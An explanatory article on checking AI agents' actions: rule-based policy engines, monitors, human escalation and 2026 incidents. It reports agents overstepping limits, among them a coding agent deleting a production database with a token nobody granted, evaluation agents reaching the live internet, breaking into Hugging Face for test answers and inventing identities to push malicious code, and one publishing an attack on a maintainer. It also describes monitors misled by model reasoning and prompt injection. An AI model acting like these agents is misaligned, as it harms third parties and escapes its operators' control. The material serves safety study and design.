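# Monitoring what AI agents do: runtime guardrails, human escalation and legal accountability

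## What changes when an AI system can act as well as answer?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans and uses tools to take several steps towards a goal. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can also issue a payment, change a record, book a delivery or run a command on a computer. These actions may cause harm, so people who run agents have begun to check actions as well as words. Some use a runtime guardrail, which is software that can allow, block, change or hold an action while the agent works. Some use a monitor, which watches the agent's work and raises alerts. Most pass at least a few decisions to a person, which is called escalation. Regulators and courts are working out which of these checks the law requires and who is legally responsible when they fail.

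There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents usually share, namely some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal set by a user.

### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent only reads and produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, holds the agent's instructions (its role and the rules it should follow), its memory of earlier exchanges, and a list of tools, which are other programs that the harness can run when the model's output calls for them.

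*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts fit together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

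A shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds, reschedule deliveries and send email. A customer writes that the kettle in order 112 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The harness puts her message into the prompt, and the model returns a request to look up order 112. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt, which now shows that the order was for one $40 kettle, delivered on Tuesday. The model then returns a second request, "refund order 112, $40". At this point the request is still only text, and no money has moved. It becomes an action when the harness passes it to the payment system and $40 leaves the shop's account. The payment system confirms the refund, the harness adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model returns "I have sorted out your refund."

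Nobody writes an agent's sequence of steps in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing travel expenses. If a hotel bill exceeds a nightly cap that the agent has no record of, it might stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of what it read, decided and did in one task. The same complaint from two customers may lead to different trajectories.

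### One refund or ten

Suppose a fault makes the payment system report an error after it has paid the refund. The model keeps requesting the refund until the tenth attempt returns a confirmation. The shop has then refunded $400 for a $40 kettle, and the customer receives the same sentence as before.

Many companies filter what their chatbots write to catch abuse, dangerous advice or private data. Such a filter would correctly pass "I have sorted out your refund" whether the agent had issued one refund or ten, because nothing is wrong with the sentence. A more accurate filter would do no better. Filtering the tool calls would hardly help either, since "refund order 112, $40" reads the same the tenth time as the first. To catch the tenth refund, a check has to compare the proposed action with the state of the account or with the agent's trajectory, either of which would show that nine refunds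 have already gone out.

There is little good evidence that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation will also refuse to carry them out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, sent them requests they should refuse, and scored the written answers and tool calls separately. In one run the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had requested the protected clinical data anyway. Even when the instructions told the models to verify authorisation before any call, 219 runs, about one in twenty, combined a written refusal with a forbidden call. Among runs with a written refusal, the share that also contained a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's share rose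 to 79%.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that follows the last tool call, so some of these refusals may have come after the agent had already acted. A late refusal can still help after a data lookup, because the agent may not pass the data on, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, isolated the failure more cleanly. They gave five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) matched versions of each harmful request, with and without tools, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in plain chat. With ordinary tools available, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe call, depending on the model. The 10% figure is weak evidence of safety, because that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named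 the tool to use, and this difference in wording may account for part of the gap, though probably not most of it. When Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named a tool with requests that only described a goal, naming the tool made a significant difference to forbidden calls in only one of six models.

However, there is some evidence that refusal in text can carry over to action. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduces the gap in open-weight models and reports a small training experiment using 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls fell while harmless ones continued. In other combinations the training did damage, and two models stopped calling tools even for harmless requests. A company therefore has to measure tool calls to find out whether refusal has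 carried over in the model it uses.

### Harm in a sentence and harm in an action

When a chatbot produces a false sentence, a reader sees it first and may well disbelieve it. The ten refunds go first to the payment system, which processes them. The customer sees them next and has little reason to complain. The shop may find out when somebody reconciles the accounts.

An agent's mistake may spread before anyone notices it. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A faulty refund rule, for example, would apply to every customer who writes in overnight. IMDA warns that at such speeds overseers have difficulty stopping an unauthorised action before it does harm. A chatbot's error can also reach many people, but each of them still has to act on it.

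An AI system's written answer can be withheld or corrected, but some actions cannot practically be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' systems and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. The share would presumably be much higher for an agent that mainly makes payments and sends emails.

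The same study could examine these calls only one at a time, so it could not show another difference, which is that harmless steps can add up to harm. Each of the ten refunds was for the right amount, to the right customer, on a real order. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure early in a task and then, through ordinary steps, orders far too much stock. An attacker can also exploit this weakness. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which individually harmless calls combined into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%.

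An agent also acts with someone else's authority. A chatbot's answer has only the authority its reader gives it, but a tool call carries a credential, a key or password that the receiving system accepts as proof of permission. The payment system will issue a refund on the shop's key whatever prompted the request. If the agent runs on a manager's login, its actions appear in the log under the manager's name. IMDA advises companies to give each agent its own identity, record on whose behalf it acts, and stop users from granting an agent wider permissions than they hold.

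### Action-space and autonomy

People who call an agent powerful may mean that it can do a lot or that it works unsupervised, and IMDA treats these as separate properties. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved. An agent that searches the shop's records all night without supervision but can't change them has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

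IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which in the shop would look like this:

- *Agent proposes, human operates.* A member of staff reviews and approves every action, down to the rescheduling of a parcel.
- *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any refund, and staff can pause it or take over at any time.
- *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails, for instance for a refund above $200.
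- *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval, though staff may audit its actions afterwards.

The level of human involvement determines how often a person checks the agent's actions, but the company still has to choose what triggers a check. A $200 limit on each refund, for example, would not have caught the ten $40 payments.

That choice depends on what each action can do. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Here are three of the shop agent's actions, ranked from least to most worrying by reach and reversibility alone.

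| Action | Whom it reaches | How the shop undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reschedule a delivery | One customer and the courier | Moves it back, if the van has not left |
| Issue a refund | One customer and the shop's bank account | Asks for the money back, and may not get it |
| Send an email | Anyone with an address, perhaps the whole customer list | Sends a correction |

IMDA counts both payments and sent communications as irreversible, so the refund and email tools are ranked by their reach. Their order would change if the shop restricted the email tool to the customer who had written in, or did not cap refunds. The ranking also leaves out cost, and one uncapped refund could easily hurt the shop more than a clumsy email.

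### Why an agent might take a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of how the company checks its coding agent's actions, lists four reasons.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent started deleting the shared copies as well. The shop's agent would be overeager if a customer asked where her parcel was and it refunded the delivery charge without being asked.

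An AI agent may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. An agent working for a shop might send test refunds through the live payment system.

An attacker may manipulate an AI agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming email. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that the same attack may produce misleading text in a chatbot and an unauthorised, irreversible action in an agent with tools.

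Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they were not seeing this in practice, though they test for it before every release. This is a developer's judgement of its own models, and it is weaker evidence than the incident log provides about overeager action.

In all four cases the defence is to block the action, so the cause matters little there, but it matters a great deal for the repair. It also matters for detection, because an overeager or mistaken agent produces no hostile text and its reasoning reads like sensible problem-solving, so a search for bad intentions would find nothing. The engineers chose to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said."

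Safeguards can take three forms. A check before the action applies a rule or a judgement to the tool call and can stop it. A monitor or an auditor examines the trajectory after the action and tries to limit or reverse any damage. A human approval step makes the agent wait for a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

### What reading the text still catches

Filters on text are still needed, because text can cause harm by itself. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses to review their agents' replies for errors about products or cancellation rights, which a check on tool calls would never find. An AI system can also defame someone without making a tool call. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction in May 2026 forbidding Google to repeat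 false claims about two publishers in its AI-written search summaries. According to OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), a Delaware court has let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over statements by Google's Bard chatbot proceed, though that decision is not a finding of liability.

The strongest reason to check an agent's written output is to prevent the disclosure of personal data. With no special safety instructions, between 11% and 57% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, depending on the model, contained a forbidden tool call followed by personal data in the written answer. A filter on the answer could have kept the data from the person who asked, though it could not have prevented the call.

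A message that an agent sends is also an action. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him for prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* adds that an apology followed. The harm came from the words, which reached the public because the agent could publish them. The shop's agent therefore needs both kinds of check on its email, one on the wording and one on who receives it and how often.

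## What has gone wrong when agents acted, and how was it noticed?

Most of the well-documented cases of AI agents doing damage date from 2026. One happened at a small company that used an agent for ordinary work. The others happened during tests in which AI developers or a government institute told agents to break into simulated computer systems, and the agents went on to act against real ones. In every case, it matters how fast the damage happened and how long someone took to notice, because a monitor that takes an hour to trigger a response cannot stop an action that finishes in seconds.

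### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing.

The system rejected the agent's login details. Instead of stopping to ask, the agent found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. The volume held the live database, and nobody had asked the agent to delete it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posting the next day as lifeof_jer, said in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the database and its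 backups were gone in nine seconds.

The token could do far more than PocketOS needed. The company had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions, according to Bekele's *The 9-Second Database Wipe*. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single environment, which follow the principle engineers call least privilege. A token limited to staging could not have touched the live data.

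There was no confirmation step either. Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, carried out the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it. When a person made the same deletion on Railway's dashboard, it took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it in the meantime.

The backups disappeared along with the data. Crane said that Railway kept them on the same volume. Abdelwahab said that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway held separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS was left with one usable backup, which was three months old.

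The deletion was obvious without a monitor because the service had stopped working. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane spent hours with his customers reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway then recovered the database, presumably from the off-site copies, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and now waits before deleting backups.

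### Model, tool or host?

Crane blamed the maker of the coding tool and the hosting company, Railway, and he faulted the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Railway replied that the request carried a valid token and that its API had treated it like any other, but conceded that its process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which level of access to pick. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interpreted this as admitting some culpability. Several people discussing Crane's post on a FreeBSD forum blamed PocketOS for letting an agent reach both the live data and the backups.

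The case against the model rests partly on an explanation that Crane asked it for afterwards. The model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and had neither checked whether the volume was shared nor read Railway's documentation. One forum member objected that a program which predicts text cannot confess to anything. The objection is fair when applied to motives, because a model's later explanation is new text and may not describe what led to the action. But anyone with the log can verify the explanation's factual claims, such as that the model never checked whether the volume was shared.

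These accusations are compatible. The model took a step that nobody had authorised, PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and Railway carried out an irreversible command without a pause. Railway's share of the blame is the easiest to establish, because the company had already built a delay but applied it to only one of two routes. With the delay in place, the same mistake would have caused an outage that PocketOS could have fixed with a click. Who has to pay for such a loss is a separate question that depends on contracts and the law.

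Railway now steers agents towards a newer connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools keeps an agent from improvising commands, but the shop's agent could issue ten refunds for one kettle using a tool the shop had given it. Abdelwahab's claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### The AI Security Institute, 25 to 28 July 2026

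An agent that contacts strangers on the internet may be harder to notice than one that deletes a database and stops a business, because its operator's own systems may keep running normally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such a case in July, and its *Incident Report* is unusually precise about how staff found it.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting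 it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agents did not have to escape to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

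On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving one of the test systems. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert they had terminated every run and isolated the machines.

That hour covers only the response. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so detection took up to three days, and the alert led staff to only one of the ten runs. They established the extent of the problem afterwards, by having automated tools and expert readers search the transcripts of all 122 runs. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, which could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

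Most of the safeguards that worked were precautions taken by other people. The maintainer read the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which each agent ran, also kept the agents away from the institute's other systems. The incident hardly tested the sandbox, though, because no agent tried to break out.

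AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it had added real-time monitoring of evaluations, tighter controls on internet access and checks on test design, and was resuming most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had said in August that the new monitoring would be able to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

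### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had more warning than AISI, and its agents did more damage. In early July it was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of very hard tasks that require an agent to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the intrusion happened between 11 and 13 July.

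OpenAI's technical report lists the earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
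- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, a second alert led staff to take the service offline and rebuild it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July, an alert at 12:03 UTC started the investigation that uncovered the breach. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, and in the hours between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

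Hugging Face had found the intrusion by itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a language model that sorts through its security alerts. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, and the two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

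OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on much of its other work but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour while reviewing the incident, and a monitor tends to do well on a case its makers have just studied.

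Alerting people earlier might not have been enough. Those who received the 27 June alert correctly worked out that the agents were using a message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule on responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the wider monitoring. Previously somebody had to make the case for stopping, but responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

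### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 runs, the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had asked the models to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network and had told them they had no internet access. But a configuration error in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

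The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. The two affected organisations that it could initially reach had noticed nothing. In one incident, a model published a malicious package on a public software registry. The registry's own security system limited the incident by removing the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

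In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. The intrusion had happened in January, so it went unnoticed for roughly seven months even though Anthropic had a complete record of it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It accepts that monitoring the logs in real time, or reading them more thoroughly, would have helped.

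Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote, and finds that they were reckless and read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic replayed the first three incidents, a new monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it was misled by the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Monitors that can block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, though these were also tests on known cases.

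Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an error by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during a cybersecurity test, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Irregular said this was the same fault Anthropic had reported. It had also told OpenAI on 29 July of a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. The disclosures from Irregular's tests are therefore better evidence of one faulty environment than of three independent failures. Meta's statement gave no dates for the intrusion or its discovery. Two days after the disclosure, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask for a time-stamped account from the first unauthorised action to detection.

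Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. This fits Anthropic's case well but OpenAI's less so, because OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the breach, and the people who received it were not required to stop the test.

### Why these cases give no rate

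Nobody has a count of all the actions that agents take, so a list of incidents cannot show how often agents go wrong. Two of the disclosures include totals. Agents acted out of bounds in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate is nearly two thousand times higher because the two organisations set up and selected their runs so differently. Both figures are of little help in estimating how often a shop's refund agent would go wrong, because they come from tests in which agents were told to attack something and the usual safeguards were removed.

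Researchers disagree about how much such tests show. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and thinks that talk of agents going rogue hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the incidents more seriously because agents from several developers used methods that their operators had not authorised. The PocketOS incident, which happened outside the laboratory, gives his view some support. The agent had an ordinary task and no instruction to attack anything, but it used a credential that nobody had given it for the job.

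The public record also over-represents damage that is easy to see. A company that loses its database goes offline, and its founder may post about it, but a shop that pays too many refunds may never find out. Nobody would have listed the organisations in Anthropic's cases if Anthropic had not gone looking. Entries can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, describes significant data loss, although Railway got the data back.

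### Time to harm and time to detection

In the table below, time to harm is counted from when the agent had the access it needed, or from the start of the run if that is unclear. Time to detection is counted from the first harmful or unsanctioned action until the agent's operator recognised what had happened. The table omits Meta because the company's statement gave no times.

| Incident | Time to harm | Time to detection | How the operator found out |
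|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | A day at most | The service stopped working |
| AISI | No harm found | Up to 3 days | General security alert |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 3 days | 9 days | Security alert, then comparing notes with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, earliest case found in July | Within a run of 10 to 34 hours | About 3 months | Search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, case found in August | Within a run of 10 to 34 hours | About 7 months | Second search of old transcripts |

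In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases there was time to intervene. AISI took an hour to get from alert to full stop, and OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs. If either response had started when the agents first got online, it would have been fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that took three days to develop. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do, and months-long delays in detection support her argument.

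Faster detection would not have saved PocketOS's database. A single call did the harm, and an engineer watching the agent's every step would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. Each email the shop's agent sends can likewise do harm before anyone can step in. Actions like these have to be checked before they run, or the system that receives the command has to make them reversible, as Railway's dashboard already did.

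## How do fixed rules stop an action before it happens?

A rule-based check is the simplest way to screen an action before it runs. It applies fixed logic outside the model, such as refusing any refund above $500. The result does not depend on what the model has written or how persuasive the customer was. But someone has to define in advance what is forbidden, and the check can only stop actions that pass through it.

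### One intercepted tool call

Suppose the shop's agent has read the complaint about the cracked kettle, and the model returns "refund order 112, $40". Without a check, the harness would pass this straight to the payment system. With one, the call takes a longer route:

1. The harness sends the call to a gateway, a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools.
2. The gateway extracts the tool's name (refund) and its arguments (order 112, $40). It adds facts that the model did not supply, such as which agent is asking, which customer has logged in and what time it is.
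3. A policy engine, the program that applies the rules, compares the call with each of them and returns allow, block or hold.
4. On "allow", the gateway forwards the call to the payment system. On "block", it sends back a refusal, which the harness adds to the prompt. On "hold", the call waits, usually for a person.
5. The gateway logs the call, the verdict and the version of the rules that produced it.

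An instruction hidden in a customer's email may change what the model proposes, but it cannot edit a rule stored in a different program. This protection disappears if the agent can bypass the gateway, so the key to the payment system should be stored only in the gateway, where the agent cannot read it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) similarly argues that a policy engine gives the company no guarantee if the agent can skip calling it.

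The policy engine may also break down and either fail open, which lets every call through unchecked, or fail closed, which lets none through. Kaptein and colleagues accept only failing closed where a regulator requires the guarantee. If the shop's engine failed closed for an hour, no refunds would go out during that time, which is annoying but would probably cost less than an hour of unchecked refunds.

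### What a rule can limit

The most reliable rule is to withhold any tool the agent doesn't need. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. For example, IMDA says a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the whole web. Least privilege would also have kept PocketOS's token away from its live data. IMDA also recommends permissions that the agent cannot transfer and that expire after a set time or at the end of a session.

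Other rules narrow the tools that remain:

- An allowlist names the permitted values and excludes everything else. The shop's agent might be able to email only the address on the customer's order.
- An argument limit restricts a value in a single call, such as the amount of a refund.
- A rate limit restricts how many calls can go through in a given time, say 20 refunds an hour.
- A spending cap restricts the total amount of money over a day or a task.

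Many companies write these rules as code, in text files that staff can review, test and roll back like any other software. There are languages for the purpose, such as Rego and Cedar. In ordinary words, a rule for the refund tool might look like this:

```
when the agent calls refund(order, amount):
    block   if the order belongs to a different customer
    block   if amount is more than $500
    allow   otherwise
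```

Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules that organisations need to be simple thresholds of this sort. They suggest templates that let a compliance officer fill in the numbers without programming. They also recommend starting each new rule in a flag-only mode, in which the engine logs what it would have blocked but lets the call through. After a week, the shop would know how many genuine refunds exceed $500 before the rule had blocked any.

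### Rules that remember earlier actions

The rule above would allow an expensive mistake. Suppose a customer returns a $400 coffee machine, and the false error that led to ten kettle refunds causes the agent to issue ten refunds again. Each refund is below $500, so the check allows all ten and the shop pays $4,000.

To prevent this, the policy engine needs a record of what has already gone out. The shop can add one line above "allow":

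```
    hold    if refunds to this customer today + amount is more than $1,000
```

The first two $400 refunds bring the day's total to $800. A third would bring it to $1,200, so the engine holds it. The shop has still overpaid by $400, because the cap limits losses without detecting the mistake. It would not have stopped any of the kettle refunds, since ten refunds of $40 come to only $400. A rule limiting refunds on each order to what the customer paid would have stopped the second payment in both cases. The daily cap is also worth keeping, because it limits losses from errors nobody thought of, such as an agent refunding a customer's entire order history.

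The engine has to add a refund to the total when it lets the call through. If it waited for the payment system to confirm the refund, the false error that misled the agent would also keep the total at zero. The drawback is that a refund that actually fails still uses up part of the customer's limit.

Timing can cause a similar problem. If a customer has already had $400 back and two of the shop's agents each propose another $400 at the same moment, both checks may show $600 left and allow the payment. Dakota, a payments company, warns developers in its documentation that looking up the remaining budget doesn't reserve it, so another payment can use it up first. The system therefore has to check the total and add to it in one step.

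Some rules depend on the order of events. An agent may have good reason to read confidential records and to send email outside the company, but an outside email sent after reading the records could leak them. The shop could forbid outside email once the agent has opened a confidential record. To enforce this, the engine needs to store only one flag, which it sets when the agent opens the record and checks whenever the agent proposes an email. But the rule can also block legitimate emails. If the customer's own order history counts as confidential, the agent can no longer write to her about it after opening it, so the shop would have to define "confidential" narrowly or make an exception for her own records.

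How many rules a company needs about the order of steps depends on its trade. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) analysed the policies that customer-service agents have to follow in a widely used set of tests. In telecoms, 54% of the requirements concerned steps in a fixed order, because troubleshooting means diagnosing, instructing and then verifying, compared with only 3.6% in retail. Nearly all the retail requirements were still procedural, such as identifying the customer before changing an order, but a check can usually verify those when the agent proposes the change. A shop can therefore enforce much of its policy with rules on the refund call itself.

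### What a policy takes in and what it returns

Kaptein and colleagues put all such rules into one formula. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path (everything the agent has done so far in the task), s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Here is what four rules for the shop would require.

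| Rule | What the policy engine needs as input |
|---|---|
| This agent may not delete orders | The agent's identity and the type of action |
| No refund above $500 | The amount as well |
| No outside email after reading confidential records | The path so far |
| No more than $1,000 a day to one customer | Refunds by all the shop's agents that day |

An ordinary access list is a special case of the formula that returns 0 or 1 based only on the agent's identity and the type of action. The paper's abstract describes prompts as a special case too, but the paper's argument implies that a prompt is not a policy. For example, telling an agent never to refund more than $500 makes large refunds rarer but does not block them.

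The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. An auditor can then reproduce any verdict from the log. A second AI model's opinion may vary between runs, so the framework treats it as another step in the path, which a rule can take into account.

Most policies return only 0 or 1, but some are graduated. For an outside email, a policy might divide the sensitivity of the most sensitive record the agent has read by the highest level on the scale, so that a level 2 record on a scale of 5 gives 0.4. The engine then combines the results of all the policies into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

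v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The company chooses the values of v at which the engine lets the action pass, pauses it or blocks it. If ten policies each return a low score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.40, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The multiplication also treats the policies as independent, but rules about the same email tend to overlap, so the true figure would often be lower.

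A bigger difficulty is that turning these numbers into real probabilities would take a large collection of ag

 trajectories in which people have marked the violations, and nobody has one. Kyvvu, a company where two of the three authors work, has built a policy engine based on this approach, and it treats the scores as indications of severity. The paper reports no experiments. Its lasting contribution is probably the list of inputs, which a company can use to see, for example, that a product that checks only tool names cannot apply a daily cap.

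### Which policies a check can guarantee

Some policies sound reasonable but cannot be enforced in advance. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves which policies can be. The proof counts a check as successful if it never lets through an action that breaks the policy and never interferes with an agent that is complying.

According to the theorem, a check that is given correct facts can meet both conditions if and only if two requirements hold. The policy must be what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning that every breach occurs at a definite action, after which nothing could put it right. The check must also have enough memory to recognise that action when the agent proposes it.

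The shop's daily cap passes this test. The breach would occur at the third $400 refund, and recognising it takes one running total per customer and a trustworthy clock. The policy "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" fails the test. An agent that has paid a refund and sent no email has not yet broken the policy, even an hour later, because the email may still come. Since there is never a definite action to block, the only sure way to prevent an unconfirmed refund would be to block all refunds, including those the agent was about to confirm. Monitors for conventional software can sometimes hold back a payment until the confirmation appears. In Ray's setting, the check must allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it, and it cannot take the money back.

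The shop can often replace such a policy with one that a check can enforce, such as "No new refund until the confirmation for the last one has gone out". A refund request made before then is a definite breach. This policy is slightly weaker, since the last refund of the day might still go unconfirmed.

Ray also considers whether software can find faults in the rules themselves, starting with whether a set of rules would ever block anything. No program can answer this in every case if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can answer it if the counters only rise and the rules compare each one only with a fixed limit. Daily caps and "send nothing after the customer withdraws permission" both belong to this easier group, which is a good reason to keep rules simple.

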